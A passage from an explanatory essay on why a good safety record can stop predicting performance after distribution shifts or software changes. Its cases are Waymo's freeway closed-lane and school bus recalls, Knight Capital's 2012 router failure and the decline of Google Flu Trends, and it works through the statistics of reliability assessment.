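Comparing the shares of adverse scenarios is also weaker support than it seems, because the scenarios may not be equally dangerous in the two seasons. If nearly all failures came from adverse scenarios, and each summer one was 60% more likely to cause a failure than a winter one, summer would be riskier despite having fewer of them. The comparison also omits any kind of adverse scenario that nobody has thought to list.

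### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo made this harder kind of move in November 2025, when it began offering the public rides on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A spokesperson said its cars had already driven on California freeways for years, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But opening freeways to passengers made them a regular part of the service, including the lanes closed for construction.

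The table lists the incidents Waymo later reported. The spring figures come from its amended June recall report to NHTSA, and the autumn figures from its November recall report, as summarised by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Reviewed it from 20 April, together with the next five |
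| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software and updated it |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway service and filed another recall |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and entered planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the fleet's "awareness and response to freeway closures".

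A month later, the seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes by a different route, driving from the adjacent lane between the cones that marked the closure. Measures against missed ramp signs would not necessarily prevent this, although both mistakes put a car in a construction zone. Waymo wrote in its recall report that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

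These explanations suggest different kinds of distribution shift. If the software did not recognise the closure, the correct action had changed but the software still treated the lane as open. If it recognised the closure but steered into the lane to avoid something else, the problem was an unusual combination of hazards. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cases fit each explanation.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that a passenger described a similar trip to a local television station. He said the car drove down a construction lane at 70 mph, with police and what looked like trucks around it, and that nobody answered when he and his fiancée called for help. The car eventually drove into a residential neighbourhood and stopped.

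Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The company's Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information and decided a week later to recall 3,871 vehicles. In the first version of its report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In the amended version of 2 July, it explained that the new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and enabled its remote assistance staff to do more for a car that had entered one.

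The measures act on different parts of the weighted sum. Keeping cars away from planned closures lowers the share of miles on which they meet one, while recognising cones better lowers the failure rate when they do. Stopping freeway driving completely brings that share to zero, whatever the failure rate.

Waymo began the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. A local news report, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), dates the return to late July. That may be when riders in some areas noticed it, but the company's filing is better evidence of when the return began.

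### The return of the problem in October

The incidents in the November recall report start on 1 October, 98 days after the return to freeways. It is unclear whether the summer was free of incidents or Waymo only counted from that date. Even 98 days without an incident would have been limited evidence that the update had worked. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a constant failure rate, the next 37 days would then have had about a 73% chance of passing without an incident, but there were eight.

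The spring and autumn clusters were of similar size, with 13 incidents in 38 days and 11 in 40. The June update may still have helped. Waymo had more cars by autumn, and if they were also driving many more freeway miles, the failure rate per mile may have fallen considerably. Nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without the freeway mileage. A failure rate per closed lane would be even more useful, but to calculate it Waymo would also have to count the closures its cars handled correctly.

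Conditions had changed in at least two other ways since the update. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, because the company's other vehicles could not yet drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall covered the sixth generation too. Before the June recall, the freeway service had run around Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix and San Francisco. By November it also included Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. No one has shown that either change caused the new incidents, and the ones California complained about happened in the Bay Area, where Waymo could be expected to know the roads best.

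On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. The update clearly had not solved the problem, though it may have helped, since three cars in one day are too few to estimate a new failure rate.

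Accounts of these three cars differ. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, told the Associated Press that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. According to Rivers, the recall report describes three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. The simplest explanation is that these were separate events, and that the Burlingame cars are among the eight incidents up to 6 November. The DMV places Burlingame the day before a widely filmed incident with the highway police, and Waymo places its three cars after the update. If there was only one event, either the DMV or Waymo must have the order wrong as well as the date. Some doubt remains because the DMV's public statement does not mention 9 November. In either case, Waymo reported that three of the incursions happened after the update.

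On 6 November, a Waymo car was filmed trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The police were running a traffic break, which closes a road with moving police cars instead of cones and signs. Software that has become better at recognising cones may therefore be no better at recognising a traffic break.

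### California's ban and Waymo's reply

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permits to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in California, for both paid rides and testing. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV also noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and fixes that followed 18 May. The ban became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway service in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

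On 19 November Waymo recalled the software on 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. It had no final remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. To get the ban lifted, the company must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. Meanwhile, it still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

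Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It said the same about all the closed-lane events behind the November recall, Reuters reported in Claims Journal. It also called the incidents "largely isolated", according to Potter, and pointed to its record of having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. By the 3/*n* rule, 11 incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision in about one incursion in four. The evidence is weaker still if the incursions were not independent. Of the 24 incidents that Waymo reported in 2026, 15 happened on just three days. Several cars probably came to the same closure one after another and made the same mistake, in which case the incidents happened at far fewer than 24 places.

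Waymo may well be right that the incidents were isolated, in the sense that they were rare relative to the freeway miles its cars drive. But the DMV was concerned with what a car does when it meets a closed lane with people working in it, and millions of miles without closures are no evidence about that. The DMV's response fits this reasoning fairly well. It let the service continue on ordinary streets, where Waymo has a strong record and provides more than half a million trips a week across the country, and barred the cars from the roads where the record was short and the failures had come back after a fix.

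### Flooded roads

The flooded-road recall of spring 2026 involved a different kind of mistake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the car that kept going through water on 20 April was in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected water that could be too deep to cross. Slowing down is the right response to most wet roads, so a car could drive through a lot of ordinary rain without revealing this fault.

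The recall covered 3,791 vehicles of both generations. Waymo's 20 April restrictions again changed the mix of situations the cars faced, this time through weather-related controls and map updates. These restrictions work only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect, and a car that met an unexpected flood would still have the same software.

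## When a software change undoes a good record

Restricting where a car drives doesn't change its software, but most other remedies do, and so do the routine releases that operators issue throughout the year. Strictly speaking, an early record covers only the versions that were running at the time. Even if developers change only 1% of the software, much of the record may no longer apply.

The assumption can fail because the parts of a program depend on one another. A car's software might have a predictor, which forecasts what other road users will do, and a give-way rule, which uses the forecasts to decide when the car should move out of somebody's path. Suppose the rule is flawed, so that one particular wrong forecast makes it move the car when the car should wait. If the predictor never produces that forecast, the rule can run for a hundred million miles without causing harm. A new predictor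 may be more accurate overall but occasionally produce that forecast. Replacing the predictor therefore causes a distribution shift in the rule's inputs, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

The old record therefore gives no information about how often the rule will now fail. Developers also have many places to look for failures. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts. A developer who changes one part and tests it by itself has checked none of the 99 pairs that include it.

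### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo had a very similar problem in the autumn of 2025. Its cars already had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that these features caused cars to pull away from stopped school buses only after the software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus and drove it on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

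The car could not have helped the bus by moving off. The safety researcher Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus loading children does not move until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals. The give-way features were no use there, but as long as the old predictions didn't trigger them, Waymo's developers had little reason to notice that they could be triggered.

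Waymo put the release on most of its fleet in mid-September. The first known event followed on 22 September and the first related citation on 25 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The correction reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

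The company's Safety Board then compared the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on 2 December to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the hotfix, so the recall did not change how they drove. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs, but the recall report describes only one.

### The company's count and the school district's

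Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. The Austin Independent School District (ISD), which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, counted 19 violations up to the same date. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of these came after the company wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

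| Dates | Violations the district recorded | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | No hotfix until the last day |
| 6 to 14 November | 5 | Hotfix on some cars |
| 18 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | Hotfix on every car |

The five violations in early November are weak evidence against the hotfix. Waymo's letter went out on the day the update began to reach the fleet, so any of those five cars may still have had the old software.

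The five incidents after 17 November are better evidence. In the first, on 1 December, a district official told Fox Business that a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). Another, on 12 January, followed a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. Education Week (2026) puts the district's total at 23, while the NTSB mentions a further incident on 14 January that may not be among the 24.

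The district had recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update, and it recorded five in the eight weeks after. At the old rate, eight full weeks would have brought about 12, but the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays took up perhaps three of them, which lowers the expected number to about eight. An unchanged rate would then produce five or fewer about one time in five. The hotfix probably helped, but these numbers are too small to settle it.

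The gap between 12 and 19 suggests that the cars had more than one fault. Waymo counted only the citations it had "identified as related to this behavior". The district's videos begin on 19 August, the first day of term, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Most cars did not have the new release until about four weeks later. NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* reports that schools in Atlanta recorded at least six violations between May and December, so the earliest probably predate the release as well. Waymo's report describes an "increased" rate of such events, which implies that the earlier rate was not zero.

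The videos support the same conclusion. Waymo's explanation covers cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that some of the cars in Austin drove past the bus's first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus, and Koopman writes that many did not visibly slow down. He speculates that Waymo had moved to a system that learns the whole driving task from data, which would make individual errors harder to correct, but he offers no evidence that it had.

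In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two of its cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. That sounds like work on recognising the signals, a separate problem from the give-way features. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

NHTSA later said that a majority of its incidents came after 17 November. A steady rate would also have produced a majority if the count runs to the summer of 2026 or beyond, because at least two thirds of the school weeks since August 2025 would then fall after the update. The statement does show that the violations continued. If the count includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 others must have happened after the update. It is uncertain whether all 19 are included, because Bot Mutiny found only eight Austin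 citations listed in NHTSA's summary, with the totals withheld.

Waymo told Axios that it believed the updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman concludes the opposite. He divides Austin's 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per 100 vehicles, compared with roughly one per 100 for human drivers. But a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. If each Waymo car met twelve times as many stopped buses as a private car, the violation rates per encounter would be about equal. In December 2025 NHTSA asked the company how many stopped buses each car had encountered and which software version was running during each incident. The answers would give a failure rate per encounter and show which of the November cars had the hotfix.

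### Knight Capital's router

Waymo's fault appeared once or twice a week across a city. A comparable fault at Knight Capital, whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, did nearly all its damage in 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault's history to 2003.

Knight's automated router split a customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. Its Power Peg function counted the shares the child orders had traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything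 activated it. Nothing activated it for seven years, during which the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

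On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million executions, or some 19,000 per order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

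The 97 emails had started at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. A separate batch of orders for early trading triggered them, and they named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived. The wording was a clearer sign of a problem than the number of emails, because Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years.

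Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept sending orders.

In one attempt to fix the problem, they rolled back the seven servers where the new code was working. This left those servers with the old code, including Power Peg. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so these servers also began to send child orders without end. The old version had a long and clean record, but only on orders without the flag.

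### What testing would have had to cover

Knight's new code worked, so testing it by itself would have found nothing wrong. The failure occurred in one of the four combinations of server and order.

| | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Server with the old code | Worked for years | Child orders without end |
| Server with the new code | Worked | Worked |

Knight had a few days without trouble during the staged installation, but they were little help. The exchange's programme had not opened yet, so presumably no customer order carried the flag before 1 August.

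The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the failure, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken function. The double-check would have taken less work, but even with all eight servers updated, any later rollback would have brought Power Peg back while flagged orders were still coming in. In its announcement, the SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the router even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

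Knight's fault was consistent, so testers could have found it by sending one flagged order to each server. Waymo's was intermittent, and if cars running the August release moved off too soon at one stopped school bus in 50, testers would have needed about 150 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake once. They would also have needed a reason to test stopped buses after a change to the predictions. Developers usually rerun old tests on a new version, but those tests tend to concentrate on past failures. Driving over the summer may not have helped much either, because Austin's school term began the day before the release date.

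Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. The templates separate the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that developers have implemented and deployed it correctly. The first claim was false for Waymo's August release, which reached the cars as planned but misjudged school buses. The second was false at Knight, which deployed sound new code incorrectly. Evidence for one claim would not have made up for missing evidence for the other.

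### What an old record is worth to a new version

Restarting the count after every software change is practical for common failures but not for deaths. At four million miles a week, a Waymo release with the company's usual injury rate should have about three injury crashes in its first week, compared with 15 for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take 69 weeks at that pace, and Waymo began replacing the August release after 11. Any claim about rare failures therefore has to use evidence from older versions.

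The simplest way to use the old version's record to assess the new version is to add up the doubts. An assessor might be 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below some limit, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version can exceed the limit only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. So the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version's failure rate is below the limit. More miles on the old version can reduce the 5% but not the 10%, so this argument can never justify more than 90% confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found the same kind of cap on confidence when they applied evidence from winter to summer.

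New tests can raise the figure, but it is easy to make mistakes when combining them with the old record. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) showed that using one's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can give results that are too optimistic once the new version has been tested. That prior seems cautious, especially if the new version is certain to be better.

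For example, after a short trial of an old program, an assessor might think it equally likely that the program never fails and that it fails once in 100 runs. Its replacement is certainly no worse, and it completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If the assessor uses the beliefs about the old program as the prior for the new one, the test makes a failure rate of one in 100 very unlikely, because a program that bad would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts. The estimated chance that the next run fails drops to about one in 2.3 million.

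But the developers may have improved a bad program only partly, from one failure in 100 runs to one in 1,000. The program is then better, but its remaining fault is harder to find by testing, and it has a 37% chance of passing the same test. If it passes, the assessor should still put the probability that it is faulty at 27%, and the chance that the next run fails is about one in 3,700. The seemingly cautious method underestimated that chance by a factor of about 600.

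A software release can reduce crashes overall and still handle one situation, such as a stopped school bus, worse than before. Koopman objects that most of Waymo's miles were on other software versions, and the mileage figures support him. Even at the company's later pace of four million miles a week, the August release could have covered only about 36 million of the 170.7 million miles driven by the end of 2025. He also calls the school bus incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument, which is too strong for crashes, because the reduction in injury crashes was about 82% both before and after that release. Past versions have therefore been a good guide to later versions' injury crashes, but a poor guide to their behaviour at a stopped school bus.

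### Why a fix can add a fault

A fix is new code and may contain a fault of its own, even though removing a known fault seems like the safest sort of change. If the old fault caused *r* failures a year, and the fix has a probability *q* of adding a fault that causes *d* failures a year, the fix reduces failures on average only when *r* is greater than *q* × *d*.

This condition gets harder to meet as a program matures and its remaining faults become rarer. A fault that causes an error once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.0002 errors a year. If the fix has a one-in-100 chance of adding a fault that causes an error once a year, it adds an average of 0.01 errors a year, 50 times as many as it removes. Waymo's school bus fault, by contrast, was clearly worth correcting, because it appeared once or twice a week in Austin alone and put children at risk.

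Even so, the hotfix could have introduced a new fault. It stopped the software from putting the give-way features ahead of waiting for a school bus. If it restrained those features too broadly, a car could block a vehicle that really needed to pass, though there is no sign that this happened. The update also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which change caused any later difference.

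A fix can also be too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before the router failed, another part of Knight mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. Knight limited the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its controls could stop wrong orders from its other systems.

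## Google Flu Trends and a correlation that stopped holding

Google Flu Trends, an online service that ran from November 2008 to August 2015, estimated current flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. Google revised the model only three times in those years, but the search engine that supplied its data changed constantly, and so did people's reasons for searching.

The service used searches as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies are most useful when the quantity that matters is slow to measure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Its figures took one to two weeks to appear, while Google could count searches within about a day. The CDC's figure is itself a proxy for flu,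 because doctors report symptoms without needing a laboratory test.

### From searches to estimates

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the original method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States, on any subject, and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They compared these shares with 128 weeks of CDC flu figures from nine regions, or 1,152 data points. The figures covered four flu seasons but no summers, when the CDC didn't publish any.

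The researchers tested each search term separately. In each region, they fitted a model to 96 weeks of data and checked how well its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures for the other 32 weeks. They did this four times, leaving out different weeks each time. They then ranked the terms by average correlation and tried adding up the top few, the top ten and so on. The sum of the top 45 gave the best results.

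The final model had a single input:

logit(I) = α logit(Q) + ε.

Here *I* is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that use any of the 45 terms, ε is the error, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. If α were 1, doubling the odds that a search used one of the terms would double the estimated odds that a visit was for flu-like illness. The model's estimate of illness therefore rises whenever the share of these searches rises, whatever the reason.

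The estimates had an average correlation with the CDC's figures of 0.90 in the weeks used for fitting and 0.97 in 42 later weeks that Ginsberg and colleagues had set aside.

### Why a winter term can look like a flu term

With 50 million candidates, some terms will match the flu figures by luck. If the 128 weeks in one region were independent, the best of 50 million random series would reach a correlation of about 0.46, far below 0.90. But flu levels change slowly, so each week's figure is close to the last. If the 128 weeks held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the best random series would reach about 0.91.

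Ginsberg and colleagues reduced the role of luck by favouring terms that matched the figures in all nine regions. This gave little protection against terms that follow winter, which comes to every region at about the same time. Suppose the season accounts for 90% of the variation in flu and 90% of the variation in searches about some winter sport, and the remaining variation is unrelated. The correlation between flu and these searches is then √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9, even if nobody who searches for the sport is ill.

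Of the 55 terms ranked just below the cut-off, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. Those 19 made up more than half of the group's search volume. The model's performance dropped steeply after the 81st term, "oscar nominations", was added. The top 45 terms all seemed to be about illness, but searches for a medical term can also follow the winter more closely than they follow flu.

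Testing on the 42 weeks of data set aside could not reveal this weakness, because those weeks also came from ordinary flu seasons. Only an outbreak at an unusual time of year would have distinguished search terms that tracked flu from those that tracked winter.

### The pandemic of 2009

H1N1 swine flu reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured each outbreak by adding up how far the weekly share of visits for flu-like illness rose above its normal level. The first wave totalled 10.3 percentage points in the official data and 0.3 in Google's. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

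A team from Google and the CDC examined the model's search terms in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). Complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and their symptoms, accounted for 48% of the model's search volume, while symptoms of flu itself accounted for only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for the complications less than the official flu figures suggested they would. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed those figures closely, but they were a small part of the total. Some of the gap may have come from the official figures, since people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks.

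Correlation was a poor guide to errors of this kind, because it stays the same even if every estimate is divided by 20. In New York City during the first wave, Google's estimates still correlated fairly well with the official figures (an R² of 0.78), but they rose by only 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the official figures.

Google launched a revised model on 24 September 2009. It used about 160 search terms, and its training data included the first months of the pandemic. Searches for flu symptoms now made up 69% of the model's search volume. The new model closely followed the timing of the autumn wave but underestimated its total size by about a quarter.

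The revision may also have made the model more sensitive to news. Terms containing the word "flu" rose from 2% to 38% of the search volume, and a healthy person who has just read about an outbreak is more likely to search for "flu" than for "pneumonia".

### Two years of overestimates

Copeland, Romano and colleagues explained in *Google Disease Trends* (2013), Google's own account of what went wrong, that the company had not retrained its 2009 model because the model "performed quite well on subsequent years". This contradicts Cook and colleagues, who wrote that Google updated its models every year.

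From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86%, while the CDC's figure was 1.74%. The error was only about one percentage point, but it made the estimate almost two thirds too high. The error became much more obvious the following winter, when there was more flu.

Copeland and colleagues compared the live estimates for that winter with what other models would have produced. One was the live model retrained on data up to 2012. Another used the elastic net, a form of regression that weights each search term separately and shrinks weights the data do not support.

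| Week beginning | CDC | Google's live estimate | Same model, retrained | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

The CDC's figure peaked at Christmas, but Google's estimate kept rising for another three weeks, until it was 2.3 times the official figure. Retraining would have removed about half of the excess over the five weeks. The elastic net did even better, but Google already knew the true figures when it compared the methods, so the test was easier than a live season.

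### News coverage or a changed search engine

Google blamed news coverage for the inflated estimates. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that worry among healthy people could have this effect, and the model had "spike detectors" to remove sudden jumps in searches. Most jumps caused by news last three to seven days, and the detectors did not allow for interest that stayed high all season. Google had also seen publicity affect the data in 2008, when searches for one of the model's terms rose immediately after the *New York Times* printed it. The company kept the list of terms secret.

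Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubted that news coverage was the main cause. They argued that it had probably been as heavy during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when the 2009 model's estimates were fairly accurate. That comparison is weaker than it seems because Google had fitted the model to data from 2005–06 and from the first months of the pandemic. Their stronger objection is that heavy coverage in 2012–13 cannot explain why the estimates were already far too high a year earlier.

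They put much of the blame on what they called "algorithm dynamics", meaning changes that engineers make to a service and changes in how people use it. In June 2011 Google reported that its search engine had begun suggesting additional searches, so a person who looked up flu might be offered flu treatments as well. In February 2012 it reported that the engine was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. If such prompts led people to make three flu-related searches instead of two, *Q* would rise by about half. With α near 1, the estimate would also rise by about half, even if no more people had flu.

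The run of overestimates began about two months after the first of these announcements, which fits this explanation. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell with Google's errors. But this evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders could not test the explanation properly without the list of search terms. A later re-analysis, *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), also concludes that declining accuracy played a major part in the 2011–12 errors.

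Both explanations may be right. A lasting change in how people searched would produce moderate overestimates from 2011, and the news could have added a surge in January 2013. Google's test is consistent with this, because retraining on data up to 2012 corrected only part of the error.

### Comparison with last week's figure

Lazer and colleagues also criticised "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional data instead of adding to it. They compared Google's estimates with a forecast that used only the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, and the simple forecast by 0.31. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23.

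An even simpler forecast also beat Google. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) predicted that each week's share of flu-related visits would equal the previous week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, this rule had an average error of 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google. Google's average error was still 0.38 after its 2009 revision.

The comparison was slightly unfair to Google. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, pointed out that some doctors report late, so the CDC revises its figures for weeks. Earlier comparisons had given the simple forecasts final figures that nobody had at the time. A chart by Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, showed a gap of 6.3 points between Google's estimate and the CDC's figure for the week of 13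 January. Google later put the gap at 6.04, presumably because late reports had raised the CDC's figure. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with first-release figures, the errors were 0.27 for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google. Google was still faster, because it updated its estimate daily, while the CDC published each week's figure on the Friday of the following week.

The simple rule did well because it started again from an official figure every week. Google's model used official figures only in training, according to *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), so it could repeat the same mistake for months even though new official figures would have revealed it.

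Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute their rule's success to its simplicity. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, is sceptical and asks whether the rule's adaptability explains the success instead. One of the team's own results supports her, because an equally simple rule, which used the figure from the same week a year earlier, had an average error of 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's.

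### Combining searches with official figures

Search data were still useful as a supplement to official figures. Kandula and Shaman corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% over four seasons, excluding 2012–13. In 2012–13 the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62, although an estimate from official data alone did better, at 0.43. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts one to four weeks ahead reduced their mean squared error by about a fifth. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also reports that adding Google's data to past official figures reduced the average error, by 16% to 53% depending on how much past data the model used.

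Google revised its model again in August 2013. In the next flu season, its estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.21 points, about the same as the 0.23 points for a forecast based on older CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined the two and corrected for Google's recent errors had an average error of 0.09 points, but 30 weeks were too few to be sure of the difference.

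For the 2014–15 season, Google began feeding official figures into the model as they arrived, but Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement over earlier versions. On 20 August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining the public website and give its search data to the CDC and to researchers at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect any loss of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

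Other researchers continued to track flu through searches, usually combined with official figures. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) introduced ARGO, a model that combines searches with recent CDC reports and seasonal patterns. It is trained only on the latest two years of data, so old search habits drop out. Kandula and Shaman reported that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in the unusually large outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) proposed ways to clean Google's public search data before using them to forecast hospital admissions for flu.

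Google's researchers have also returned to estimating flu from searches alone, this time using language models to summarise what people search for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot*, the new model's estimates match past flu rates even more closely than the original's did.

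## AI-written search answers after public launch

Google uses language models to write answers to searches, called AI Overviews, which appear above the usual list of links. It released them to the US public on 14 May 2024, after a year-long trial that it considered a success. Within about two weeks, Google was explaining why one of these answers had repeated a joke about how many rocks to eat.

### How a search engine writes an answer

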